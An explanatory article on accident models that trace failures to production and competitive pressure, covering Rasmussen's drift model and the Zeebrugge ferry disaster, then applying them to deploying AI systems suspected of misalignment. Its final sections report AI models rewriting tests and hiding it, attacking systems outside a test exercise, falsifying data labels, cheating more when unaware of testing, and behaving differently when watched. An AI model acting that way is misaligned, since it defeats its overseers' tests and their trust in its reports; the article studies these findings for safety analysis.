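# Accident models that trace failures to production and competitive pressure, and what they say about deploying AI systems suspected of misalignment

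## What an accident model is and how economic pressure enters it

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. Investigators use one, often without naming it, to decide what evidence to collect after an accident and when their explanation is complete. Designers use one to decide which hazards to guard against. Since the 1970s, sociologists, psychologists and engineers have built several models to explain accidents at chemical plants, on ferries and in spacecraft programmes where the organisations involved were short of time or money. These models are relevant to artificial intelligence because AI companies compete with one another and sometimes have to decide whether to deploy a system they have reason to distrust.

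The choice of model affects what an investigation finds. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), warns that a model can act as a filter, so that investigators consider only certain events and conditions. In the November 2004 blow-out at Snorre A, an oil and gas platform in the Norwegian North Sea with 261 people aboard, high-pressure gas escaped from a well beneath the platform through a damaged part of the well's steel casing. An investigator who thinks of accidents as equipment failures could stop there. But the well was already out of use because of damage to the casing in December 2003, and the blow-out happened during work to drill a new branch from it so that its slot on the seabed could be reused. An investigator with a different model would want to know how people arrived at that plan. In a report that applies six models to this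 blow-out, SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, argues for using several at once.

### Event chains and the choice of a root cause

Most accident models treat an accident as a chain of events, each leading directly to the next. Nearly every event is a broken component, a human error or a release of energy. Prevention means removing an event from the chain, or adding safeguards so that several things have to go wrong together to cause an accident. Leveson grants that these models work well for failures of physical parts and for fairly simple systems.

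*Learning From NASA Mishaps* (Chandler, 2007), a presentation from the space agency's safety office, defines two terms from this tradition, proximate cause and root cause. A proximate cause is an event or condition that occurs immediately before the undesired outcome and directly produces it. A root cause is one of several factors further back that contributed to or created the proximate cause. Removing either would have prevented the outcome. The presentation's example is NOAA N Prime, a weather satellite that fell over during ground work in 2003, at a cost of 223 million dollars. One team had removed 24 bolts and told nobody, and the engineer in charge of the next operation did not follow the procedure for putting them back. The missing bolts are a proximate cause. The lead technician and the quality inspector had both stamped the procedure without looking, and the supervisors' habit of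 allowing such stamps is a good candidate for a root cause.

It is only a candidate for the root cause, because somebody could ask why the supervisors allowed it. Perhaps they had too few inspectors, and perhaps the budget explains that. Leveson argues that a chain of causes has no well-defined start, so what people call the root cause depends on their rule for stopping. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, likewise says that the causes found after an accident depend on a "pragmatic stop-rule". An investigator who wants somebody to blame will stop at a suitable person. Leveson reviewed recent aerospace accidents involving software and found that most of the official reports stopped after assigning blame, usually to the operators.

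Chandler's own rule is to continue until the analysis reaches organisational factors such as budget, staffing or policy, or until the data run out. This takes the analysis further, but the stopping point is still a choice. An investigator who has to keep going until they find an organisational factor will almost always find one, because every organisation has budgets and policies that could have been better. Users of the newer accident models also tend to find the kind of cause they set out to look for.

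The links of a chain are as open to choice as its starting point. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot then typed R into the flight management system, the computer that was supplying navigation information. In that computer R stood for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Nobody disputes these events. Leveson lists seven ways to connect the request with the keystroke, among them:

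- the captain, in a hurry to descend, skipped the usual check by the other pilot;
- the paper chart identified Rozo as R, while the computer required the full name;
- the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate beacon identifiers;
- no worldwide standard governed electronic navigation databases.

Each of the seven fits the sequence of events but implies that a different party should change, and Leveson advises keeping them all.

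Hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was, makes the explanations that assign blame more attractive than they deserve to be. Typing a single letter without checking looks reckless to a reader who knows about the mountain, but on the pilot's chart that letter meant Rozo. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker writes in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that one of the safest bets investigators can make is that they know more about an accident than the people caught up in it.

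Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, writes that workers almost never follow instructions exactly, because the instructions' writers could not foresee every local condition or the other tasks under way. Civil servants can even strike by working strictly to rule. So after an accident, an investigator can easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone did. Rasmussen is therefore not surprised that accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor, which he puts at 70 to 80 per cent of cases.

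### The layers around the work

Two sociologists had already looked beyond the last person to touch the controls to explain accidents. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, studied public inquiries into three disasters and described an "incubation period", often years long, in which events that contradict the organisation's beliefs about its hazards accumulate unnoticed until one more event sets off the disaster. Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), emphasised the technology. He argued that where parts interact in complex ways and a disturbance spreads too fast for anyone to step in, small failures will sometimes combine into a catastrophe however good the safety devices are. Perrow later wrote, in a passage reproduced in the retrospective *Barry Turner*, that only a few disasters are of this kind and that the vast majority have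 organisational and, ultimately, sociocultural origins.

Most later models share the structure that Rasmussen gave these ideas. He treated safety as a problem of controlling a hazardous process, and drew everyone involved in that control as a stack of layers. The whole stack is a sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, companies, regulators and laws that shape its use. A ferry service, for example, includes the ship, its crew, the owner, the shipyard, the bodies that certify ships and the maritime authorities. The first three columns of the table below follow Rasmussen's diagram, and the last gives rough equivalents for an AI developer.

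| Layer | Control passed down | Information from the layer below | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews, accident analyses | Legislatures and ministries |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Incident reports | Regulators, standards bodies |
| Company | Company policy | Operations reviews | The developer's board and executives |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports | Heads of research, product and safety |
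| Staff | Actions | Observations and data | Engineers and testers |
| Work | | | Training and running the AI system |

Technology, the bottom layer, changes fastest, management structures change more slowly, and legislation changes slowest. Rasmussen reports that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. Leveson puts the average time from a basic discovery to a commercial product at thirty years in the early twentieth century and two to three years when she wrote, and adds that companies no longer have time to test carefully before use. A rule can therefore be out of date on the day it takes effect. Rasmussen describes how the United States responded by giving employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, which leaves the details to the companies. The detailed decisions are then made by people who know the work, and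 also by people who feel the commercial pressure most directly.

No one at any level of the system sees all of it. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen's diagram traces the accident past the crew and the doors, where a chain-of-events account could stop, to decisions made in separate departments and companies. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had all made the ship less stable. The owner had transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the berth's design called for a different docking procedure. Operations managers kept the crews short of time. Each of these people was trying to save money or time in their own area of work, and none could tell how dangerous their decision was, because that depended on what the others had done.

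### Production pressure and competitive pressure

Production pressure is pressure inside an organisation to deliver more, sooner or more cheaply. It competes with safety for time and money. NASA's Helios, an experimental solar-powered aircraft, broke up on a test flight in June 2003 after engineers changed its configuration from two fuel cells to three. They had not tested the change incrementally, and their analysis methods were too weak to show how sensitive the new configuration was to disturbances. The investigation board, in a passage Chandler quotes, also mentioned schedule pressure and a shrinking budget. NASA has no customers to lose in the ordinary sense, so the pressure came from its own funding and timetable.

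Competitive pressure is production pressure that comes from what rivals do or are expected to do. Rasmussen's example is merchant shipping in the depressed market of the 1980s. Shipowners short of business had reason to spend less on safety. Competition had "neutralised" the insurers and national maritime administrations that might have restrained them, and the owners had influence over the societies that certify ships. So competition can weaken the bodies that check a company as well as the company's own safety efforts.

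Either kind of pressure is hard to represent in an event chain, because pressure does not happen at a particular moment or produce any particular act. Many workers in a hurry take no shortcuts. "Time pressure caused the error" is therefore a weak link between two events. The Helios board had this difficulty. It did not consider the pressures unusual, and could say only that they had "some unquantifiable influence on the decision process".

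Rasmussen instead treats pressure as a condition that pushes many decisions the same way at once. He argues that the accidents at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl did not come from a coincidence of independent failures. An example with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose a plant has three safeguards and each fails on one occasion in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million occasions. Now suppose the safeguards fail only when the plant is behind schedule, which is a tenth of the time, and that each then fails one time in ten. Each safeguard's overall record is still one failure in a hundred occasions, but all three now fail together once in ten thousand, a hundred times as often.

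Bhopal is the clearest of Rasmussen's four cases. According to Leveson, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had shut off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut the workforce at their pesticide plant before the gas leak of December 1984. A maintenance worker left out a metal disk while washing pipes, and that omission can be treated as the start of the chain of events that led to the leak. Leveson believes that some other slip would have set off the accident if this one had not, and Rasmussen makes the same claim about accidents in general. This can't be tested for Bhopal, but the best evidence is that a similar leak, without the catastrophic consequences, had occurred there a year earlier.

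Chernobyl fits less well. Rasmussen attributes all four accidents to pressure for cost-effectiveness in an "aggressive, competitive environment", but a Soviet state power station had no commercial rivals, so it is at most a case of production pressure. Another problem, raised by Perrow and recorded in *Barry Turner*, is that investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Nearly every company is under some pressure, so finding pressure behind four disasters does not establish how much it adds to the risk.

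### AI systems that their developers distrust

Developers train a large AI system by adjusting a very large number of internal parameters until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Afterwards, they have to infer what the system has learned to aim at, mostly from how it behaves.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. For example, a developer might ask a coding system to make a program pass its tests, and the system might rewrite the tests instead. Misalignment is suspected when there is evidence of it but not proof. The system might rewrite the tests in a few trials and leave this out of its reports, and its engineers might not be able to tell whether the behavior is a lasting tendency or a quirk of those trials.

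Deployment means putting an AI system to use. It is internal when the developer's own staff use the system, for instance to write the company's code, and external when customers do. Internal deployment is easy to overlook because nothing goes on sale, but the system may have access to the code and computers that the developer will use to build the next one. A safety evaluation tests, before or during deployment, what harm a system can do and what it tends to do. These tests take time and skilled people, and production pressure makes both scarce.

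Unlike the people behind the Zeebrugge disaster, who could not see how their separate decisions added up, a developer in this position has a warning and must decide how much weight to give it. If the developer deploys the system anyway under pressure and harm follows, someone tracing a chain of events might identify the cause as the system's harmful action, or as the decision of the manager who signed the release. Five later models lead investigators to look further back and to give different advice about what the developer should have done: Rasmussen's migration toward the boundary of safe operation, James Reason's organizational accident, Leveson's STAMP, Scott Snook's practical drift, and the "new view" of human error with its principle of local rationality.

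## Rasmussen's model of migration toward the boundary of safe operation

Rasmussen calls the gradual movement of working practice toward an accident "migration", though most later writers call it "drift". In his 1997 model, people have freedom in how they do their jobs, and pressures lead them to use it in one direction, even if nobody is reckless.

### Boundaries and gradients

Every job leaves workers some choice in how they do it. A ferry crew must load the vehicles, close the doors and sail, but can vary who checks what, in which order and how thoroughly. Rasmussen draws these possibilities as an area with three boundaries. At the boundary to economic failure, the work costs more than the organisation can afford. At the boundary to unacceptable workload, the staff cannot keep up or refuse to go on. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, or of safe operation,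 beyond which people doing normal work can lose control of the hazard.

Two steady pressures, which Rasmussen calls gradients, act on people inside this area. Managers supply a cost gradient, which pushes work away from economic failure. Staff find an effort gradient as they discover easier ways of doing the job, and it pushes work away from excessive workload. Neither gradient is intended to move work toward the safety boundary, but together they do, because nothing in the ordinary running of the business pushes the other way.

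Companies go bankrupt and overworked staff resign, so work can cross the boundaries of economic failure and unacceptable workload. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* goes too far in concluding that work generally cannot reach them. However, people get less warning before they cross the safety boundary. A company can see bankruptcy approaching in its accounts, and tired people know that they are tired, but a crew that skips a check usually gets home on time and notices nothing.

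Work also varies from day to day for reasons largely unrelated to either gradient. Someone is ill, a part is missing, a new colleague does things differently, or a worker tries something out of curiosity. Rasmussen compares these variations to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. On their own they would not move practice in any particular direction, but the gradients make people more likely to keep the variations that save money or effort.

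People seldom know exactly where the safety boundary lies, so they work to a perceived boundary, which they hope is some way short of the real one. Rasmussen's diagram labels the gap between the two an error margin. Campaigns for a better safety culture help to maintain this margin by counteracting the gradients, an effect he calls a counter-gradient. He adds that the struggle for a good safety culture never ends, because a campaign works only while it continues.

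Rasmussen and the physician Richard Cook later applied the model to hospitals. In *Going Solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) represent an organisation's current way of working as an operating point inside the three boundaries. They stress that the model describes where pressures move the point and does not prescribe where it should be. The point is always moving, and an organisation is stable when the movements are small.

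### How long the migration takes

A simple calculation with invented numbers, which is not Rasmussen's, illustrates how the push, the variation and the margin interact. Suppose an organisation starts some distance from the boundary. Each month its practice moves by a fixed net push, which is what remains of the gradients after subtracting the counter-gradient, plus a random amount whose typical size (its standard deviation) is the monthly variation. This is called a random walk with drift.

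If the net push is toward the boundary, the organisation is certain to cross it eventually, and the average time it takes is the distance divided by the push. If the net push is away from the boundary, the organisation may never cross it. If we treat the movement as continuous, the chance that it ever does is e^(−2 × push × distance ÷ variation²).

| Starting distance | Net monthly push | Monthly variation | Result |
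|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 1 toward the boundary | any | Crosses after 20 months on average |
| 20 units | 0.5 toward | any | Crosses after 40 months on average |
| 40 units | 0.5 toward | any | Crosses after 80 months on average |
| 20 units | 0.5 away | 3 | About 11% chance of ever crossing |
| 20 units | 0.5 away | 6 | About 57% |
| 40 units | 0.5 away | 3 | About 1% |

Halving the pressure therefore delays the crossing without preventing it. A safety programme strong enough to reverse the pressure does much better, but a run of bad months can still carry the organisation across the boundary, and erratic practice makes that far more likely. Widening the margin also only delays the crossing while the pressure is toward the boundary, but it is very valuable once the pressure is reversed.

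Crossing times also vary widely around the averages. With a monthly variation of 3, about one in seven organisations like the one in the second row would cross the boundary within the first year, and about one in nine would still be on the safe side after 80 months. Several years without an accident are therefore weak evidence about which way practice is moving.

The calculation holds the push and the boundary fixed, but in a real organisation each can change in response to what has happened. Morrison and Wears simulated such responses in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* (2017) using system dynamics, which represents an organisation as quantities that accumulate over time and feed back on one another. In their account of Rasmussen's idea, the forces also shift the boundary of acceptable performance, meaning what people in the organisation are prepared to accept. A crew might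 cast off five minutes before the checks are complete, come to no harm, and treat that as normal from then on. If this happens often enough, it leads to what Morrison and Wears call "flirting with the margin", in which the organisation runs a very high risk of catastrophe.

Morrison and Wears's simulations reproduced, in a variety of scenarios, the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described. This is evidence that the verbal theory is coherent, because the pressures and feedbacks it describes are enough to produce the pattern. But the two researchers built their equations from Rasmussen's account, so the agreement cannot establish that real organisations behave this way.

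### How defence in depth hides its own decay

Hazardous plants and vehicles usually have several safeguards in series, so that one failure alone does no visible harm. This arrangement, called defence in depth, has a drawback that Rasmussen had described in an earlier paper. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen observes that people can be extremely reliable when their mistakes have immediate effects that they can see and correct. His example is driving through Paris in the rush hour. A technician who leaves a standby pump disconnected gets no such feedback, because the plant runs exactly as before.

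Cost pressure then weakens the safeguards one at a time. Someone who postpones an inspection sees the saving immediately but not the lost protection. Separate safety programmes are vulnerable for the same reason. Rasmussen points out that they have no visible results when they succeed, and he expects them to suffer first when an organisation adapts to economic pressure. Similarly, an AI developer that shortened one of several safety tests would launch its product on time and, in most cases, see no other difference.

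People can even mistake smooth production for proof of safety. In 1986 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an American nuclear industry body, argued that a plant's availability, the share of time it is able to run, was an indirect index of its safety, because poor availability goes with defective equipment and poor operation. Rasmussen accepts only that a plant that keeps breaking down is probably unsafe, since a plant can run without interruption even when two of its three safeguards have failed.

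He expected more benefit from finding hidden faults sooner than from making them rarer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of two independent safeguards breaks once a year. If the staff need a month to notice a broken safeguard, both will be out of action together for about two and a half days a year. If they notice within a day, the figure falls to about four minutes. Making the faults rarer by the same factor would have the same effect, but each safeguard could then break only once in thirty years, and a daily check is much easier to arrange. Hidden weaknesses of this sort are also central to Reason's Swiss cheese model.

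A shortcut that was harmless one day can be fatal the next, because the remaining protection depends on what other people have done, as it did at Zeebrugge.

The decay also explains Rasmussen's claim, mentioned earlier in connection with Bhopal, that if one slip were prevented, another would eventually cause the accident. Suppose ten different slips could each set off the accident, and each happens about once in ten years. The average wait for the accident is then one year. Eliminating one of the slips extends the wait from 12 months to a little over 13. The argument depends on there being many slips of similar frequency. If one slip accounts for most of the danger, removing it helps a great deal.

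### The Herald of Free Enterprise

Rasmussen's most detailed case is the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987. The British government ordered a formal investigation by a judge, Mr Justice Sheen, whose report that September gave details of 188 confirmed deaths. The total is 193 in *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, published by the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, which exists partly because of this disaster.

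The Herald was a roll-on roll-off ferry, which vehicles board by driving through large doors. According to The Maritime Executive's *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise*, its designers built it for rapid loading and unloading on the competitive cross-Channel route, and it had no watertight compartments to stop water from spreading across the vehicle deck. That evening it left harbour with 459 passengers, 80 crew and 131 vehicles on board, and with both its inner and outer bow doors open. The sea flooded the vehicle deck, and within minutes the ship was lying on its side in shallow water.

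The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin, and nobody noticed. The officer in charge of loading was supposed to make sure that the doors were secure, but company instructions also required him to be on the bridge about fifteen minutes before sailing, when he was still needed for loading. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Because nobody had reported a problem, the ship's standing orders let him assume that everything was ready.

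Rasmussen's causal tree traces these facts to separate decisions about loads, passengers, equipment and scheduling. The ship had been transferred from the Calais route to Zeebrugge, where the ramp could not reach the upper vehicle deck at high tide, so the crew pumped water into tanks at the front of the ship to lower the bow. The ship then sailed before the pumps had emptied the tanks, so its open doorway was closer to the sea. Captains had asked for a more powerful pump, but the company had considered the price of about £25,000 prohibitive.

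Sheen's inquiry also found documents showing pressure to leave quickly. In an internal memorandum of August 1986, the company's operations manager at Zeebrugge told staff to put pressure on ships' officers who were not moving fast enough. He wanted ships to leave fifteen minutes early. Few accident investigations have written evidence of production pressure that dates from before the accident and comes from the berth where the ship sailed.

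Meanwhile, in 1985, the captain of a sister ship had asked for a warning light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. Managers ashore circulated the request with mocking comments. One asked whether the crew needed a light to tell them if a man was awake and sober, and another said the company already paid someone to do the job. Another request in 1986 brought the reply that the seaman at the controls could watch the doors close.

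By then the company's ships had put to sea with their doors open at least five times. On one of those sailings, in 1983, an assistant boatswain on a sister ship had also been asleep. None of those ships came to harm, and managers who knew of some of these sailings did not warn the other captains. Rasmussen would expect such silent failures in a system that relies on defence in depth. One safeguard had failed repeatedly, calmer conditions, a higher bow or a lower speed had made up for it, and the people running the ships learned very little.

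Parts of the case fit the model less well. The 459 passengers were within the ship's limit, so the branch of the tree about excess passengers reflects the company's habits on other sailings and doesn't help explain what happened that night. Pressure explains the hurry at the berth better than it explains the refusal to fit an indicator light, which is hard to put down to the cost gradient alone because a lamp and a switch are cheap. The managers' comments suggest that they believed the existing arrangement worked and looked down on the people who doubted it.

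Sheen and Rasmussen drew different lessons from much the same facts. Sheen's inquiry placed more blame on the assistant boatswain's superiors than on him, and found a general culture of sloppiness in the company. The natural response to that judgement of fault is stricter management. Rasmussen saw managers and crews doing what their jobs rewarded, which implies that the effect of stricter management would fade unless the rewards or the information people had also changed.

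### Laying out an accident as an AcciMap

Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung developed the AcciMap to show how decisions at every level of society combine in one accident. The analyst starts from the critical event, when people lost control of the hazard, and places the physical conditions and the acts that followed below and around it. The analyst then identifies who set each condition, places those decisions on the level where people made them, and draws lines from each decision to whatever it affected lower down.

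Rasmussen's own example is a truck that ran off a road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. The table below lists part of his map and arranges the Zeebrugge facts on the same six levels.

| Level | Oil spill | Herald of Free Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy and budgets | National transport and road policy | Legislation slower than changes in ship design |
| Regulators and associations | Rules on dangerous goods and tank design | No requirement for a door indicator; shipowners' influence over certifying societies |
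| Local planning | Road maintenance and its budget | A berth that called for a different docking procedure |
| Company planning | Competition, schedules, choice of road | Transfer to Zeebrugge, pressure to sail early, refused requests |
| Events and people's actions | Truck goes too fast, leaves the road, tank ruptures | Doors stay open, ship sails, water floods the vehicle deck |
| Equipment and surroundings | Snow, a narrow road, a boulder at the roadside | Undivided vehicle deck, low bow, no light on the bridge |

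An AcciMap makes it difficult to end the explanation at the assistant boatswain, because most of the levels would be empty. But it still includes an event chain. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* (2015) describes Rasmussen's model as still building on event chains while adding the influence of social systems. The lower part of the oil-spill map is a chain in which the truck leaves the road, the tank breaks and the oil reaches the water. An AcciMap also shows only one point in time. It can record that managers pressed for early departures but not whether the pressure had grown, so it cannot by itself establish that practice had migrated.

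### Whether drift is visible only in hindsight

That gap leads to the main objection to the idea. After a ship has capsized, an investigator can list in order the decisions that made it more likely and call the result drift. Before the accident, those decisions were among hundreds of others, some of which made the ship safer, so the apparent drift may come only from the investigator's selection. Worse, the theory seems compatible with any outcome, since an accident can be taken to show that the organisation had drifted to the boundary, and the absence of one to show only that it has not reached it yet.

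Dekker's book *Drift into Failure* (2011) is more exposed to this objection than Rasmussen's model is. Its title contains the outcome, even though Dekker has long warned investigators about hindsight. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* compares the two. Rasmussen attributes drift to economic and workload pressures, while Dekker attributes it to complexity, in which small, locally sensible choices add up and minor changes can have large effects. An observer can at least predict which way Rasmussen's pressures will move a system before anything has gone wrong, but a series of sensible choices in a complex system has no such direction until the outcome is known.

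Rasmussen argues that a causal explanation convinces people whose experience already matches it, which is a reason to distrust persuasive ones. His earlier paper gives the example of a house fire attributed to a short circuit. People from a region of wooden houses and open wiring will accept this explanation immediately, while people who live in brick houses will want to know more. Readers who expect companies to cut corners will likewise find a story about drift convincing with very little evidence.

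The Zeebrugge documents are a partial answer to the objection. The memorandum about early sailing, the requests for a light and the earlier voyages with open doors all date from before the capsizing, and several captains saw the danger and asked for a remedy. But Perrow's complaint about investigations also applies here, because no judge examined the files of ferry companies that had not lost a ship.

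To make the model testable, researchers would have to choose their measurements before they know the outcome. For a ferry company, they could record the share of departures on which the crew confirmed that the doors were shut before casting off, together with some measure of commercial pressure. The model would be in trouble if:

- the share held steady for years at companies under heavy pressure that made little effort to resist it;
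- the share fell just as fast at sheltered companies with no reason to hurry;
- investigators regularly found that every safeguard had been in good order until several failed independently at the same time.

Researchers would also need to measure the effort to resist migration. Otherwise a defender of the model can explain away every stable company by claiming it had a strong counter-gradient that nobody observed. A single company would provide little evidence, because crossing times in the random walk vary widely around their average. Economists have compared accident rates between richer and poorer companies in several industries, and these comparisons avoid some of the difficulties.

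Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, proposes a way to observe drift in software systems before they fail. Much of the useful data on these systems comes as shares of a whole, such as how engineers divide their time. If the share for testing falls from 20 per cent to 10, or the share for new features falls from 60 to 50, subtraction treats the changes as equal, although the first halves the share for testing. Krasnovsky argues that standard methods for detecting anomalies can therefore confuse a harmless trade-off with a build-up of risk, so he uses a geometry suited to shares. He also notes that software changes so often that a fixed set of measurements can go out of date before the rare failure occurs. The paper is a proposal and does not yet answer the objection, but it is right to take on the task of showing that drift can be observed before a failure.

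### Making the boundary visible

Rasmussen doubts the most obvious way to improve safety, which is to move normal work further from the boundary, because people adapt by using the extra room. He mentions radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars. A captain with radar can keep up speed in fog, and a driver who trusts the brakes can follow more closely. Owners and customers had used up the Herald's margin of stability in the same way. The result can be worse than before if the new design also leaves less room to recover. For example, a car that grips well until it suddenly slides gives its driver less warning than one that starts to slip early.

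Rasmussen considers it more promising to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them practise working near it. This can also save money, because an organisation that does not know where the boundary lies has to rely on a large fixed safety factor. People under pressure tend to erode that safety factor without knowing how much is left. If managers can see the remaining margin, they can use some of it deliberately and stop before they reach the boundary.

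Rasmussen starts from the risk analysis that an industrial plant's designers did to get it approved. The calculated risk holds only if certain assumptions remain true, such as how often someone tests a valve. He wants operators to treat these assumptions as conditions to monitor for the whole life of the plant. Since managers cannot read the safety report before every decision, he proposes computer systems that show the current level of safety and alert managers when somebody has broken a condition. He sums up the requirement in a sentence from control engineering: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." On the Herald, people took the absence of a complaint as the sign that the doors were closed.

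The reforms after Zeebrugge included both kinds of measure. Commercial Motor's *Disaster at sea* lists indicators on the bridge, which make the boundary visible, and rules from 1990 that widened the margin. The rules required new ferries of this type to have 49 centimetres more height between the waterline and the vehicle deck, and flaps to let flood water escape. By Rasmussen's argument, the indicators are likely to keep their value longer than the wider margin, but a margin that regulators require and shipyards build into the ship is harder to use up than one that depends on habit. Heavier loads can still reduce it by making the ship sit lower in the water.

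Knowing where the boundary lies may not be enough if an organisation lacks the spare capacity to step back from it. Cook and Rasmussen describe hospitals that became more efficient by cutting slack, and so lost the reserves that had absorbed surges in demand. A minor event in one ward could then disrupt a distant one. Surfing Complexity contrasts Rasmussen's work with that of the safety researcher David Woods, who emphasises this lack of spare capacity. He thinks that cost pressure makes systems brittle, so that they perform badly near their limits, and he studies how organisations can extend those limits when they need to.

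Rasmussen also restricts his remedy to cases where somebody can find the boundary. Engineers can often find it for nuclear and chemical plants, whose physical structure limits how an accident can develop. For less structured kinds of work, he called finding the boundary a research issue. A bow door is an easy case because a switch can detect whether it is open or shut. A developer that suspects an AI system of misalignment may have no comparable measurement.

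## When misalignment cannot be detected, where is the boundary?

A ferry captain can look at an indicator light to learn whether the bow door is shut. A developer that suspects an AI system of misalignment needs to know what the system would do in situations it has not yet met, and may have no instrument for that. Rasmussen's preferred remedy, which is to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people doing the work, would then be out of reach. The case for this pessimistic view has three premises and a conclusion:

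1. An organisation under pressure stays safe only if its people can sense how close they are to the boundary.
2. With a misaligned AI system, the position of the boundary depends on the system's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do in different circumstances.
3. Developers learn about dispositions from tests, which sample only some circumstances, and a system that recognises a test may behave differently in it.
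4. Pressure to deploy can therefore carry a developer across the boundary without anyone feeling resistance on the way.

### Margins, access and instructions

People can avoid a boundary they cannot see by keeping well away from it, so the first premise is too strong. For an AI system, keeping away means imposing restrictions that would limit the damage even if the system were badly misaligned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's most capable model, describes several. OpenAI encrypted the model's files, restricted its first internal use, and monitored all work in which the model used tools, with a system that could alert people who had the power to stop it.

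The weakness of this approach is that these restrictions slow the work down, and Rasmussen expects wide margins to erode under pressure. A developer that cannot tell where the boundary is can still be safe, but only if somebody protects the margin from people who would reduce it to save time.

Two tests of Astra by outside organisations support the second premise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which the internet seemed reachable by accident. Other AI models simulated the tools, so no real target was at risk. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs,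 but in none of 20,000 when the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

No failures in 20,000 runs makes a true failure rate above about 0.015 per cent unlikely, but only for that task with those instructions. Astra did falsify data in a version of the task that differed by a few extra sentences. Naval architects can calculate how a ferry's stability changes as its load increases, but nobody has a comparable formula for how a model's behaviour changes with its instructions.

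These results also show that the developer can move the boundary without knowing exactly where it is, because the developer writes the instructions and decides what the system can access. For example, a system without internet access cannot attack anything online. But to decide how much access is safe, the developer again needs to know the system's dispositions, unless it grants so little access that it could tolerate the worst the system might do.

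### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by looking for mentions of being tested in the reasoning the model writes before answering or acting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also examines the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is connected to a concrete choice the model made.

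The table combines figures from OpenAI's card with Anthropic's results, as quoted by the blogger cheema in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The last two rows come from a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

| Setting | Model | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
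| Simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's deception and sabotage scenarios | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Same, at the same reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Same, at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Anthropic's automated audit | Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Same | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Same | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
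| Test of whether models respect warnings | Six models | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| Comparable real use | The same six | 4.6% to 23.5% |

The settings and measures differ too much to compare the tests with one another, but within each of the first three, the newer model shows more awareness. According to Infobae, OpenAI expects this to continue because a test that looks realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

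Awareness matters only if it changes what a model does, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of that change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports a small experiment that tried to measure it, though peralice calls the experiment very tentative. Models were given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

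A larger experiment, on ten mostly older models, also found a difference. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports that researchers in India asked the models to follow rules that conflicted with values such as sympathy. The models followed the rules 5 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when told that somebody might be monitoring their answers.

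Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. All six of their models respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Performance depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8 per cent of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

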